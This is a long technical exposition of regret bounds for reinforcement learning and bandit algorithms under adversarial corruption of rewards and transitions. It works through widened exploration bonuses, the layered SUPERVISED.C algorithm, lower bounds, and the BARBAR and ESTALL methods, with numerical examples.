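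If the adversary stopped after 40 tries, the learner would recover, because its next try of *good* would give a reward of 0.9 and raise the score. But that try comes only after 2,800 episodes of *bad*, which add 1,120 to the regret. After 52 corrupted tries the learner never recovers, because the score of *good* is below 0.5 and the score of *bad* never gets that low. The threshold for the number of corrupted tries is 4L, so it grows only with the logarithm of K.

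An adversary can stop early against an algorithm that discards actions permanently. Active arm elimination takes the remaining actions in turn and drops one when its confidence interval lies entirely below another's. With intervals of the same width as the bonus above, zeroing the rewards from the first 207 tries of *good* is enough to eliminate it by episode 414. In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) pointed out that both kinds of algorithm base most of their decisions on a short initial phase, so corrupting a logarithmic number of steps at the start can remove the best action.

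Simulations in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) show the same pattern. An attacker made a standard optimistic algorithm choose the worse of two actions in all but two of ten million rounds. Without the attack, the algorithm chose that action 156 times. Most of the tampering came near the beginning, when a large alteration lowered the better action's average reward. The total tampering needed to keep that average low grew slowly afterward.

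Multi-step problems are vulnerable too. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that an attacker who replaces some of the learner's actions before they reach the environment can steer an optimistic form of Q-learning to a policy of the attacker's choice, using an amount of corruption that grows only logarithmically with time. But according to *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026), in some linear MDPs an attacker who corrupts rewards cannot steer an optimistic learner this way if the total corruption grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

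### The extra term in the bonus

The fix is to make the bonus large enough to cover the corrupted samples as well as the random error. Lykouris and colleagues derive the size of the extra term by comparing the learner's data with an idealised version in which the reward and next state at every corrupted step are redrawn from the nominal MDP. The idealised data contain only random error, which the usual bonus covers.

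What remains is the difference between the real and idealised averages for a pair (s, a). If the adversary corrupts at most c episodes, the two data sets differ in at most cH observations. An observation consists of a reward, which can be wrong by at most 1, and a next state, whose value V⋆ can be wrong by at most H − 1, so replacing one observation changes the sum by at most H. The average over N visits therefore moves by at most cH · H/N, and the new bonus is

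b(s, a) = min{H, 2H √(2L/N) + cH²/N}, with L now equal to ln(64SAH³K²/δ).

The cap at H is harmless because the estimate and the true value both lie between 0 and H. With this bonus, the same induction as before proves optimism.

The new term includes one factor of H because the learner may visit the same state-action pair at every step of a corrupted episode. If each state belongs to a single step, as in the three-state example, a corrupted episode contributes at most one observation to each pair, and cH/N is enough. The term is also coarse because, like C_ep, it counts corrupted episodes regardless of how much they were altered. Summing the magnitudes of the alterations instead gives (C_rew + H·C_tr)/N, which is much smaller when the alterations are slight.

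In the one-state problem, the new term is c/N. With c = 52, *good* still scores about 1.5 (before the cap) after 52 corrupted tries, so the learner keeps taking it and soon collects clean rewards. If the adversary uses its whole budget on *good*, the learner takes *bad* at most about 280 times and so loses at most about 112, compared with about 3,980 under the ordinary bonus.

### Why the cost is additive

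As in the uncorrupted proof, regret is of the order of the bonuses along the learner's path. For a pair with n visits, the new terms add up to

cH² (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) ≤ cH² (1 + ln n),

and over all pairs to at most cH²SA(1 + ln KH). The corrupted episodes themselves add at most cH more. Corruption also distorts the estimate of p̂·V̄, where V̄ is the learner's own value function and not V⋆, but that error has the same form, cH²/N, and raises the total only by further factors of H. The full bound of Lykouris and colleagues is, up to powers of H and logarithms in the first term,

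Regret ≲ min{√(SAK), GapComplexity} + S²A ln K + cSA ln K.

The corruption term is additive because the share of false observations, when their number is fixed, shrinks like 1/N, while random error shrinks only like 1/√N. This depends on the tabular setting, where each state-action pair has its own average. For linear models, the corresponding bonus adds on the order of c√(dK) to the regret.

For example, if H = 5, c = 100 and L = 20, the bonus's statistical term is 63.2/√N and its corruption term is 2,500/N.

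| Visits N | Statistical term | Corruption term | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.32 | 25.0 | 5 (capped) |
| 874 | 2.14 | 2.86 | 5.00 |
| 1,562 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.632 | 0.250 | 0.882 |
| 100,000 | 0.200 | 0.025 | 0.225 |

The cap applies up to about 874 visits. Until then, the learner gives the pair the highest possible score of 5, as if it had never visited the pair. The bonus stays this large because 100 corrupted episodes can contain 500 visits to the same pair, so after 500 visits every observation could be false. With c = 0, the bonus would drop below the cap after 160 visits.

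Between 874 and about 1,560 visits, the data begin to affect the learner's estimates, but the term for possible corruption is still larger than the term for random error. Doubling the number of visits halves the corruption term. Beyond about 1,560 visits, the random-error term is larger, and halving it takes four times as many visits. In general, the two terms are equal at N = c²H²/(8L), so a corruption budget ten times larger moves the crossing point from about 1,560 visits to about 156,000.

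Regret depends on the sum of the bonuses, and the statistical terms take longer to catch up with the corruption terms in that sum than in a single bonus. If we ignore the cap, the corruption terms for one pair add up to more than the statistical terms until the learner has visited it about 50,000 times. Corruption is therefore a lower-order term for large K, but describing it that way can be misleading for a few thousand episodes.

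### Budgets that are too small or too large

The guarantee holds only if the true number of corrupted episodes is at most c. With more corruption, the bonus may not cover the error in the estimates, and the original attack works again. In the one-state problem, a learner with c = 20 never returns to *good* once the adversary has corrupted 119 tries. The adversary needs more than 21 because the statistical part of the bonus also gives some protection, but the amount depends on the rewards, and the theorem does not guarantee it.

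A budget that is far too large causes needless exploration. Suppose the learner sets c = 1,000 but there is no corruption. It takes *bad* up to about 2,990 times and loses nearly 1,200, compared with 32 for ordinary UCBVI. This loss comes from the algorithm, not from a loose analysis, because the learner cannot rule out *bad* until c/N is smaller than the gap between the actions. That takes about c/gap tries, and each try loses the gap, so the total loss is about c regardless of the gap.

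One solution is to set the guess to c = √(K/(SA)). The corruption term cSA then equals √(SAK), so the worst-case regret keeps its uncorrupted rate up to logarithms and factors of H. The guarantee covers any number of corrupted episodes up to the guess. For three states and two actions, that is about 40 episodes out of 10,000, or 408 out of a million. The tolerated share falls from 0.4% to 0.04%, so this guess suits an adversary whose corruption does not grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

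Lykouris and colleagues concede that their main algorithm, which needs no corruption budget, does no better in the worst case than the fixed guess. Its regret is of order C√(SAK) for large K, up to logarithms and factors of H. If C grows as a power of K smaller than √K, this is worse than the fixed guess's √(SAK). If C is larger than √(K/(SA)), neither bound is useful.

With the fixed guess, the learner gives up the much smaller regret possible when the gaps are large. GapComplexity for the three-state example is about 81 and does not grow with K. At K = 1,000,000, the guess of 408 makes the corruption term cSA ln K about 34,000, and this term grows like √K ln K. To keep the regret polylogarithmic in K, the learner has to set c to about ln K, which is 14 here and makes the corruption term about 1,160. But a budget of ln K cannot cover corruption that grows as any positive power of K. A learner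 with a single fixed bonus therefore has to choose between tolerating polynomial amounts of corruption and exploiting large gaps. Wei and colleagues later achieved regret of √K + C in the worst case and 1/Δ + C when there is a clear best policy, without knowing C.

### A sharper algorithm and a matching lower bound

When the budget is known, the dependence on C, S and A in these bounds is close to the best possible. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruption and Its Application to Block MDP*, proved a regret bound of order

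√(SAK) + S²A + CSA,

with only logarithmic factors of H. Their algorithm, corruption-robust monotonic value propagation (CR-MVP), is given the number of corrupted episodes in advance. The total reward of an episode is at most 1 in their setting, so for rewards of up to 1 per step the bound has to be multiplied by H. The leading term is then H√(SAK), the same as for the sharper version of UCBVI without corruption.

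The adversary in their model is stronger than the one in Lykouris and colleagues' model. Zhengguang Zhang's *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and Applications to Block MDP* (2021), a set of seminar slides on the paper, describes a post-action adversary that falsifies what the learner observes but leaves the true state and reward unchanged. Its example is a robot that receives perturbed camera images of an unchanged scene. False observations contaminate the learner's estimates and also make it choose actions for a state that it is not in. Regret compares the best nominal value with the true rewards that the learner earns under corruption.

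CR-MVP compares the learner's counts with the counts it would have had without corruption. For each pair and each transition, the two differ by at most C. The bonus has one part for random error and another for the bias due to false counts, and together they are large enough that the score from corrupted data is never below the optimistic score that clean data would have given. Optimism for the clean score then carries over. (The abstract counts corrupted episodes, whereas Zhang defines C by corrupted time steps, so the two versions of C can differ by a factor of up to H.)

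The lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid regret of order CSA once K is at least 2CSA, even if it knows C. Zhang outlines the argument for the one-state case. For example, suppose one action has a reward of 0.5 and all the others have a reward of 0. Each variant of this problem changes the true reward of one of the other actions to 1, but the adversary shows the learner a reward of 0 the first C times it tries that action. Until the learner has tried that action more than C times, it sees the same data in the variant as in the original problem.

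The learner must therefore either try every action more than C times or try some action less often. In the first case, it loses at least 0.5 × C × (A − 1) in the problem without tampering. In the second, it loses at least 0.5 in almost every episode of the variant where that less-tried action is the best one. The factor S appears when the learner can steer to any of about S states and any of the SA state-action pairs might be the hidden good one. The learner then has to check every pair, but the adversary needs a budget of only C because it has to hide just one.

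The factor A in this argument depends on when the adversary acts. If the learner randomises, a pre-action adversary must also use budget on episodes in which the learner then chooses a different action. Some loss linear in C still remains. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme consider two actions with rewards 1 and 0 and an adversary that makes them look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess during those rounds and loses C/2 on average.

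Ye and colleagues later proved a similar lower bound of (H − 2)(d − 1)C/64, where d is the feature dimension and C is the known amount of corruption under their own measure. Their adversary corrupts only when the learner takes the best action, and stops when its budget runs out.

### Decoding errors as corruption

Assuming a known corruption budget is more natural when the corruption comes from another part of the learner's own system than when it comes from click fraud, where the number of false clicks isn't known in advance. Wu and colleagues apply their result to block MDPs, in which a small number of hidden states governs the rewards and transitions. The learner sees only a rich observation, such as an image, drawn from a distribution that depends on the hidden state. There may be infinitely many observations, so a table of them is useless.

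A learner with a decoding function that maps each observation to a hidden state can keep a table of the decoded states. Each decoding mistake is then equivalent to a falsified observation, because the learner records the wrong state and acts on it while the environment continues from the true one. These mistakes match the adversary in the model, so a bound on the decoder's error rate gives a bound on C.

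For the CSA term in the bound to stay below √(SAK), the decoder can make at most about √(K/(SA)) mistakes, which over KH steps is an error rate of about 1/(H√(SAK)). With three hidden states, two actions, two steps and 10,000 episodes, that is roughly one mistake in 490 observations. With this application, Wu and colleagues obtained the first computationally efficient algorithm for block MDPs whose regret grows like √K.

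## Several learners with different tolerance for corruption

If the corruption budget is unknown, any single widened bonus will usually be too small or too large. The alternative is to run several base learners in parallel, each suited to a different amount of corruption, and use the more tolerant ones to correct the rest. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme developed this idea for bandits, and Lykouris and colleagues extended it to MDPs. This approach doesn't require an estimate of the budget, but corruption multiplies the regret instead of adding to it, because the tolerant base learners learn slowly.

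### Subsampled layers in a bandit

The simplest version assumes that the learner knows C, defined in this setting as the sum over rounds of the largest change to any action's reward. It runs two copies of active arm elimination, one fast and one slow. In each round it picks the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise, and only the chosen copy acts and records the reward. A pre-action adversary cannot tell which copy will act, so each unit of corruption reaches the slow copy with probability 1/C. Over the whole run, the slow copy receives about one unit on average, and at most ln(1/δ) + 3 units with probability 1 − δ. This limit does not depend on C and is about 6 for δ = 0.05, so slightly wider confidence intervals are enough to cover it.

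When the slow copy eliminates an action, the learner also removes it from the fast copy. The fast copy may already have dropped the best action by mistake, so it can end up with no actions. In that case, the learner plays an action that the slow copy still keeps.

If C is unknown, the learner runs about log₂ K copies, called layers, and picks layer ℓ with probability 2^{−ℓ}. Every layer with 2^ℓ ≥ C receives at most about one unit of corruption on average. The learner doesn't need to know which layers these are, because an elimination in any layer applies to all the faster layers but never to the slower ones, so false data in a fast layer can't affect a slower one.

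With L = ln(AK/δ), the regret is of order

Σ (A·C·L + ln K) · L / gap(a), summed over the suboptimal actions a.

C multiplies 1/gap in this bound because the learner has to wait for the slow layers, even though they receive hardly any corruption. In the one-state problem where *good* gives a reward of 0.9 and *bad* gives 0.5, with K = 1,000,000, δ = 0.05 and C = 100, the first layer with 2^ℓ ≥ 100 is layer 7, which acts in one round out of 128. With clean data, it has to try each action about 750 times before it can drop *bad*. That takes 1,500 of its own rounds, or about 192,000 rounds altogether. In the worst case covered by the proof, the faster layers choose *bad* during all of that time and lose about 77,000 in reward. A learner that knew C and added C/N to its intervals would lose at most about 640.

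In this problem the allowance is much too pessimistic, because 100 corrupted rounds are too few to remove *good* from even the fastest layer. But the proof has to cover cases where the fast layers do fail. In those cases, nothing corrects them until layer 7 has enough data.

An algorithm with logarithmic regret on clean data must incur some loss proportional to C under corruption. Such an algorithm rarely tries the action that looks worse, so during some long stretch of rounds it must try that action only a constant number of times. If the adversary corrupts the rounds before that stretch so that the better action looks worse, the algorithm has almost no chance to find out until the stretch is over. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme use this argument to show that, for some C that grows as a power of K, regret is at least of order C with constant probability.

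The lower bound from Lykouris and colleagues does not require the corruption level C to multiply 1/gap. Gupta, Koren and Talwar made the corruption term additive for bandits in 2019. According to Lykouris and colleagues, that improvement depends on choosing actions at random with probabilities set by the actions' estimated gaps, and nobody knew how to make such a method work in an MDP.

### Uniform elimination on a combination lock

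Lykouris and colleagues prove that the most direct adaptation of the bandit method can fail for exponentially many episodes, even without an adversary. This adaptation keeps an active set of actions for every state and step and chooses uniformly at random from that set.

Their theorem covers any learner that keeps upper and lower bounds on Q⋆ and chooses uniformly at random among the plausible actions. An action is plausible if its upper bound is at least as high as every other action's lower bound. The bounds can come from any method, provided that on every MDP with the given states and actions they are correct throughout the run with probability at least 1/2.

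The hard case is again the combination lock, but with fixed transitions. The secret sequence is action 1 at every step, and completing it gives the only reward, which is 1. The best policy therefore has value 1, and a uniformly random policy has value A^{−H}.

The proof compares the lock with a second MDP that has the same transitions but no reward anywhere. Every action is optimal in the second MDP, so correct bounds can't rule out any of them. Until the learner plays the full sequence of H correct actions, it sees the same data in both MDPs, so it computes the same bounds in both.

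While no action has been ruled out, the learner plays the full sequence with probability A^{−H} in each episode. Over K ≤ A^H/4 episodes, the probability of ever playing it is at most 1/4. In the MDP without reward, the bounds are correct throughout with probability at least 1/2, so with probability at least 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 they are correct and the learner never plays the sequence. This event has the same probability in the real lock, because the data are identical. When it happens, the regret in every episode is 1 − A^{−H} ≥ 1/2. The expected regret is therefore at least K/4 × 1/2 = K/8.

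With two actions and 20 steps, the theorem applies for up to 262,144 episodes, and by then the expected regret is at least 32,768. A learner that deliberately returned to untried actions could open this lock in a few dozen episodes.

Uniform play in a bandit gives every remaining action at least a 1/A share of the rounds, but in the lock it reaches the last live state in only one episode in 524,288. The learner therefore almost never collects the data it needs to eliminate anything. Optimism avoids this problem because the Bellman update carries the large bonus of an unvisited state back to the start of the episode, which steers the learner toward that state.

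With optimistic learners, however, a more tolerant layer has no way to correct a less tolerant one. UCBVI never rules out an action as suboptimal. It only stops choosing the action once its upper bound falls below another action's, and corrupted data may have made that bound too low. The algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues therefore combines optimism with active sets. Each layer chooses optimistically among the actions that the more tolerant layers have kept as plausible.

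### How SUPERVISED.C divides its data

The algorithm, SUPERVISED.C ("supervised value iteration with corruptions"), has about log₂(KH) layers, which is 23 for a million episodes of five steps. Each layer keeps its own collection of episodes. After every episode, the algorithm picks one layer at random and adds the trajectory to that layer's collection. It picks layer ℓ with probability at most 2^{−ℓ} for ℓ above 1.

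Suppose the adversary corrupts 100 episodes. Layer 7 is the first tolerant layer, because 2⁷ = 128 is the first power of two above 100. The general limit implies that it receives at most 100/128, or about 0.8, corrupted episodes on average. The exact average depends on H and is smaller, about 0.13 for five-step episodes. Each layer ℓ ≥ 7 receives fewer than 2 ln(16ℓ²/δ) corrupted episodes with high probability. For layer 7 and δ = 0.05, this limit is about 19.

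Each layer computes two sets of estimates. The local ones use only the layer's own episodes, and the global ones use every episode so far. Both use the widened bonus for a known budget:

local bonus = 2H√(2L/N_ℓ) + 2H² ln(16ℓ²/δ)/N_ℓ,

global bonus = 2H√(2L/N) + 2^ℓ H²/N.

Here N_ℓ is the number of visits to a pair in the layer's own episodes, and N is the number in all episodes. L is a logarithm as before, and both bonuses are capped at H. The local bonus allows for 2 ln(16ℓ²/δ) corrupted episodes and the global bonus for 2^ℓ. The table compares these allowances with 100 corrupted episodes when H = 5 and δ = 0.05.

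| Layer | Share of all episodes received | Corrupted episodes received, on average | Local allowance | Global allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82 | 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 1.6 | 17 | 16 |
| 7 | 0.13% | 0.13 | 19 | 128 |
| 10 | 0.012% | 0.012 | 21 | 1,024 |

In layer 1, both allowances are too small, so both bonuses can fail. Layer 4 has a large enough local allowance, but its global bonus covers only 16 of the 100 corrupted episodes. From layer 7 upwards, both allowances are large enough, and each layer's upper and lower bounds on Q⋆ hold with high probability.

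The subsampling protects the tolerant layers only against a pre-action adversary. An adversary that could see which layer would receive an episode could use its whole budget of 100 corrupted episodes on layer 7, whose local bonus allows for only 19.

The global and local estimates are both necessary. Layer 7 receives only about 1,300 of a million episodes, and if its bounds depended on those alone, they would shrink too slowly to limit the mistakes that layers 1 to 6 make in the other episodes. With the global estimates, every visit by any layer tightens layer 7's bounds. The local estimates are necessary in the highest layers, where the global allowance for corruption is too large to be useful. Layer 23's global bonus allows for 8.4 million corrupted episodes, more than the whole run contains, so it stays at the cap, while its local bonus allows for only 24.

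### How tolerant layers restrict the others

Before each episode, SUPERVISED.C works through the layers from the most tolerant to the least. The top layer starts with every action in its active sets. Each layer then runs value iteration backwards from the last step and computes an upper and a lower value for each action:

Q̄_h = the smallest of H, the global estimate plus the global bonus, and the local estimate plus the local bonus;

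Q̲_h = the largest of 0, the global estimate minus the global bonus, and the local estimate minus the local bonus.

Each estimate is the average reward plus the expected next value, as in UCBVI. The next upper value V̄ is the highest Q̄ in the layer's active set at the next state, and the next lower value V̲ is the highest Q̲ in that set. The layer's policy chooses the action with the highest Q̄ in the active set. The next less tolerant layer receives the same set without any action whose Q̄ is below V̲.

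For example, suppose layer 7 puts the value of going left from *start* between 0.80 and 1.05 and the value of going right between 0.45 and 0.75. Going right cannot be the best action if these bounds are correct, so layers 1 to 6 have to go left, whatever their own data suggest. Now suppose the interval for going right is 0.40 to 0.85. It overlaps the other one, and a less tolerant layer may go right. Layer 7 still limits the damage: the loss cannot exceed 1.05 − 0.40 = 0.65, and this limit shrinks as layer 7's intervals shrink. (The actual loss is 0.32.)

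The algorithm recomputes all the sets before each episode, so a removed action can return, whereas the bandit method eliminates actions permanently. A set can't become empty, because the action with the highest lower bound always passes its own test. The sets only shrink from higher layers to lower ones, so any action that layer 1 may choose is plausible according to every layer above it. False bounds in layers 1 to 6 never affect the active sets of layer 7.

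### Switching layers within an episode

Layer 7 can restrict the others only in states where its bounds are tight. This causes difficulty in an MDP because layers with different policies reach different states, which Lykouris and colleagues call trajectory mismatch. The problem does not arise in a bandit, which has only one state. If corrupted data lead layer 1 to states that layer 7 would never reach, layer 7 has no policy data from them, and no layer has tried the actions that layer 7 ranks highest there. The global estimates include layer 1's visits, but layer 1 may keep choosing the same actions.

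SUPERVISED.C therefore lets the layer in control change during an episode. Every episode begins in layer 1. At each step, the first included, the algorithm moves from the current layer ℓ to a more tolerant layer n with probability

2^{−(n−ℓ)} / (2nH),

and otherwise stays. It never moves back down within the episode. The layer in control at the last step receives the whole trajectory.

In some episodes, layer 1 chooses the first actions and layer 7 takes over from the state layer 1 has reached. Layer 7's optimistic policy explores from there, so layer 7's bounds become accurate in the states that the less tolerant layers visit. When episodes have five steps, about 82% of them stay in layer 1 throughout and about one in 750 ends in layer 7.

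Moving only upwards keeps the active sets consistent. If an episode ends in layer 7, every action in it came from layer 7 or a lower layer, so every action is in layer 7's active set. Moving only upwards also limits the number of corrupted episodes in the tolerant layers' data, because the probability that an episode ends in a given layer roughly halves with each layer up.

The algorithm is computationally efficient. Its main computation is one value iteration per layer before each episode, which in the example means 23 value iterations instead of one.

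### From valid bounds to a regret bound

The analysis depends on three properties. First, layer 7 and the layers above it have correct bounds. Second, every layer chooses only actions that are plausible according to the layers above it. Third, each tolerant layer takes control often enough, from any step onwards, for its bounds to shrink.

The ordinary proof for optimism requires the learner to take the action with the highest Q̄. Layers 1 to 6 may not do so according to layer 7's estimates. Let V̄, V̲ and Q̄ stand for layer 7's bounds, and let π be the policy that the learner actually follows. If π takes action a in state s, then a is plausible and Q̄_h(s, a) ≥ V̲_h(s). Define the Bellman error as

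E_h(s, a) = Q̄_h(s, a) − r(s, a) − p·V̄_{h+1},

the amount by which the upper value exceeds the true reward plus the expected upper value of the next state. Since V̄_h(s) is at most Q̄_h(s, a) + V̄_h(s) − V̲_h(s),

V̄_h(s) − V^π_h(s) ≤ E_h(s, a) + p·(V̄_{h+1} − V^π_{h+1}) + (V̄_h(s) − V̲_h(s)).

Applying this inequality at every step bounds the episode's regret by two sums along the learner's path. The first sums the Bellman errors, which are of the order of the bonuses, as in the ordinary proof. The second sums the gap between V̄ and V̲ in each state, and it appears because the learner may take any plausible action instead of the most optimistic one.

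The gap between V̄ and V̲ in a state is a sum of bonuses along the path that layer 7's optimistic policy would follow from that state to the end of the episode. The learner usually doesn't take this path, since layer 1 stays in control. Bonuses shrink only for the state-action pairs that the learner visits, so the proof has to relate this path to the ones the learner takes.

It does so with the visitation ratio ρ. This is the largest value, over all pairs and steps h, of the probability of reaching the pair if layer 7 takes over at step h, divided by the probability of reaching it in actual play. If layer 7 actually takes over from any given step with probability at least 1/ρ, then ρ times the expected bonuses on the real path is at least as large as those on the imagined path. The regret of an episode is therefore at most about ρ(1 + H) times the expected sum of bonuses along the path the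 learner follows.

The factor C comes from ρ. In the example, layer 7 takes control at the first step with probability 1/4,480 (7 × 5 × 128 = 4,480), and then keeps control to the end about 96% of the time. In general, such takeovers by layer ℓ are on the order of ℓH·2^ℓ episodes apart. For the first tolerant layer, 2^ℓ is less than 2C_ep and ℓ is only logarithmic in C_ep, so it takes over about once in C_ep·H episodes, up to a logarithmic factor. The exact bound on the ratio is 4e·C_ep·H log₂(2C_ep).

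This is the same waiting time as in the bandit, where layer 7 acted in one round out of 128. The extra factor of H arises because a takeover can happen at any step. The takeovers must be divided among the steps, and the probability of switching can be only about 1/H per step if a layer is to stay in control until the end of the episode with constant probability.

For episodes that end in a layer ℓ above layer 7, the ratio is at most 4eHℓ, with no factor of C_ep. This is because, given that an episode ends in layer ℓ, the algorithm must have switched to that layer at some step, and the chance that it had done so by any particular step is at least of order 1/(ℓH). The proof bounds the regret of these episodes using the layer's local bonuses, whose allowance for corruption is only logarithmic. It bounds the regret of all episodes that end in layer 7 or below using layer 7's global bonuses.

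Over the run, those global bonuses sum to √(SAK) + C_ep·SA, up to factors of H and logarithms. The first term covers random error, and the second allows for corruption. Multiplying both by the visitation ratio gives C_ep√(SAK) + C_ep²·SA. One factor of C_ep in the last term comes from the wide bonuses layer 7 needs, and the other comes from how rarely layer 7 takes control.

### The regret theorem for tabular MDPs

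The full theorem also has a version for large gaps. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the regret of SUPERVISED.C is at most

min{C_ep H^{7/2} √(SAK), C_ep H⁴ · GapComplexity} + H⁶(S²A·C_ep + SA·C_ep²)

with probability 1 − δ, for C_ep of at least 1. The algorithm doesn't need to know C_ep, the gaps or which of the two bounds is smaller.

The GapComplexity term comes from clipping, which replaces small errors with zero. A suboptimal action can look plausible under layer 7's estimates only while their errors are large compared with the action's gap, so errors much smaller than the gap don't contribute to the regret. If the error after n visits is √(c/n), then N visits contribute about 2√(cN) in total. If errors below g count as zero, only the first c/g² visits contribute, and their total of about 2c/g doesn't grow with N. The proof sets the threshold for a state-action pair at about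 1/(8H) of its gap, or at gap_min/(8H²) if that is larger. Optimal actions have zero gap, so they need the second threshold, which produces the gap_min term in GapComplexity.

Another refinement reduces the dependence on the number of states from S to √S in the main term. The learner's V̄ depends on the same data as p̂, so a direct bound on the error in p̂·V̄ has to hold for every possible value function at once, which adds a factor of √S. Lykouris and colleagues split V̄ into V⋆ and V̄ − V⋆, as Azar and colleagues did. Since V⋆ is fixed, the usual bound for an average applies to the first part without the extra factor. In the second part, both p̂ − p and V̄ − V⋆ shrink as data accumulate, so their product affects only the lower-order terms.

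The benefit over a single learner with a fixed corruption budget is clearest when there is little corruption and the gaps are large. If C_ep stays constant, the regret grows only polylogarithmically in K, and the learner needs no advance estimate of the corruption. The powers of H are high, but Lykouris and colleagues did not try to optimise them, and they consider only one extra factor of H inherent in the technique.

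The bound becomes vacuous once C_ep reaches about √K, because C_ep² is then about K, the total reward available, whatever the gaps. The √K version of the first term also reaches order K at that point. The GapComplexity version would stay below order K under much more corruption, so in that case C_ep² is the limiting term.

In small problems, the other factors lower the threshold further. The table uses the three-state example with K = 1,000,000 and a GapComplexity of 81, and omits constants and logarithms. The total reward available is at most 2,000,000.

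| Corrupted episodes | GapComplexity term | S²A·C_ep term | SA·C_ep² term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,296 | 1,152 | 384 | 2,832 |
| 10 | 12,960 | 11,520 | 38,400 | 62,880 |
| 100 | 129,600 | 115,200 | 3,840,000 | 4,084,800 |

By this count the guarantee is already empty at 100 corrupted episodes, although √K is 1,000. The theorem also multiplies the last term by ln²(KH), about 210 here, which makes the bound empty even at 10 corrupted episodes. The theorem therefore describes how regret grows in very long runs but gives no useful number for a problem of this size. The algorithm may do much better than the bound, since the proof assumes that layers 1 to 6 make every mistake that layer 7's intervals permit.

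The theorem dates from the first version of the paper in November 2019, which covered only tabular MDPs. Lykouris and colleagues added a version for linear MDPs in April 2020, then published a short abstract at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2021 and the full article in *Mathematics of Operations Research* in 2025. The journal abstract contains the same framework, with the elimination lower bound and the tabular and linear guarantees, and no stronger result.

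In the 2021 version, Lykouris and colleagues named the C_ep² term as the main limitation in the tabular case. Some bandit algorithms could already exploit large gaps and keep regret sublinear whenever C grew more slowly than K. Lykouris and colleagues left open whether one algorithm could do both for MDPs.

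## Sampling whole policies and estimating them together

Chen and colleagues brought additive corruption terms from bandits to MDPs. Their algorithm treats each policy as one action of a very large bandit and never permanently discards a policy. They proved the first regret bound for this problem in which unknown corruption adds to √K without also multiplying it, with separate terms for C_rew and C_tr. However, the bound includes a C_tr² term, and the algorithm has to go through the policies one at a time.

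### A bandit algorithm that never drops an action

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) introduced the underlying bandit algorithm, BARBAR. It runs in epochs, each roughly four times as long as the last. At the start of epoch m, each action i has an estimated gap g_i, based only on the previous epoch. BARBAR sets a target of n_i = λ/g_i² plays for each action, where λ is a logarithmic factor, so the epoch lasts N = Σ n_i rounds. In each round it picks action i at random with probability n_i/N. At the end of the epoch, it divides each action's total reward by n_i and subtracts the result from a cautious estimate of the best average. The difference becomes the action's new gap, with a minimum of 2^{−m}.

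In the one-state problem where *good* gives 0.9 and *bad* gives 0.5, the gap is 0.4. Once the estimate is accurate, *bad* gets 6.25λ plays per epoch, however long the epoch is. *Good* gets 64λ plays in epoch 4 and 1,024λ in epoch 6. The number of epochs is logarithmic in K, so the regret on clean data is also logarithmic in K.

As with subsampled layers, the random choice limits the effect of a pre-action adversary, because an action that gets a share n_i/N of the rounds also gets about that share of the epoch's corruption C_m. Dividing by n_i leaves a bias of about C_m/N for every action, including those BARBAR rarely takes. The exact error bound is 2C_m/N + g_i/16, where the second term covers random error.

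The effect of early corruption fades because each epoch starts from fresh data. A little carries over because an action whose gap looks too large gets fewer plays, which makes its next estimate less accurate. In the analysis, this leftover error shrinks by a factor of 8 per epoch while the possible number of plays grows by a factor of 4, so the number of wasted plays halves each epoch and their total stays proportional to the original corruption. The regret is of order A·C + Σ 1/gap, up to logarithms.

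The factor A comes from BARBAR itself, not just from the proof. Suppose the best action has reward 1, the others have reward 0, and the adversary sets every reward to zero throughout one late epoch. All the actions then look equally good, and in the next epoch BARBAR takes each of the A − 1 wrong ones on the order of C times. Later bandit algorithms avoid this. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) fixes the epoch lengths so that an adversary can't lengthen them, and *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) proves a bound of order log K + C for a different method.

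A small MDP with ten states, two actions and 20 steps has 2^200 deterministic policies, or about 10^60. BARBAR would have to play each one separately, and the factor A in its corruption term would be about 10^60. Chen and colleagues needed a way to estimate many policies from the same episodes.

### Simulating policies from stored transitions

The simulation procedure is adapted from *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020). Every time the learner takes action a in state s, it stores the reward and next state in a list for that pair. To simulate another policy, it starts in the first state, looks up the policy's action, and takes the first unused entry from the list for that pair. It then moves to the next state in the entry and repeats these steps until the episode ends. In an MDP the outcome depends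 only on the current state and action, so an unused entry is as good as a new observation. If a list runs out, the simulation fails at that pair.

Chen and colleagues' version is called ESTALL. Its inputs are a set of M policies, a target accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. It goes through the policies in order and tries to simulate F trajectories of each, where

F = 8S²A²H⁴ ln(2M/δ)/ε².

All list entries become available again for each new policy. If at least 6εF/(SAH) of the F simulations fail at some state-action pair, ESTALL runs the policy in the real environment for 6F episodes and adds everything it observes to the lists. Otherwise, it accepts the simulations and counts failed ones as zero reward. A policy's estimated value is its average total reward over the F trajectories.

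If ESTALL begins the three-state example with the policy that goes left everywhere, followed by the one that goes right everywhere, it has to roll out both. The first yields about 5.4F outcomes of going left in *good* and 0.6F of going left in *poor*, and the second yields about 3F outcomes of going right in each. Simulating any of the other six policies takes at most about 0.9F outcomes from *good* and 0.5F from *poor*, so ESTALL needs no more rollouts. This saves nothing in such a small problem, since ESTALL uses 12F episodes and running all eight policies F times would take only 8F.

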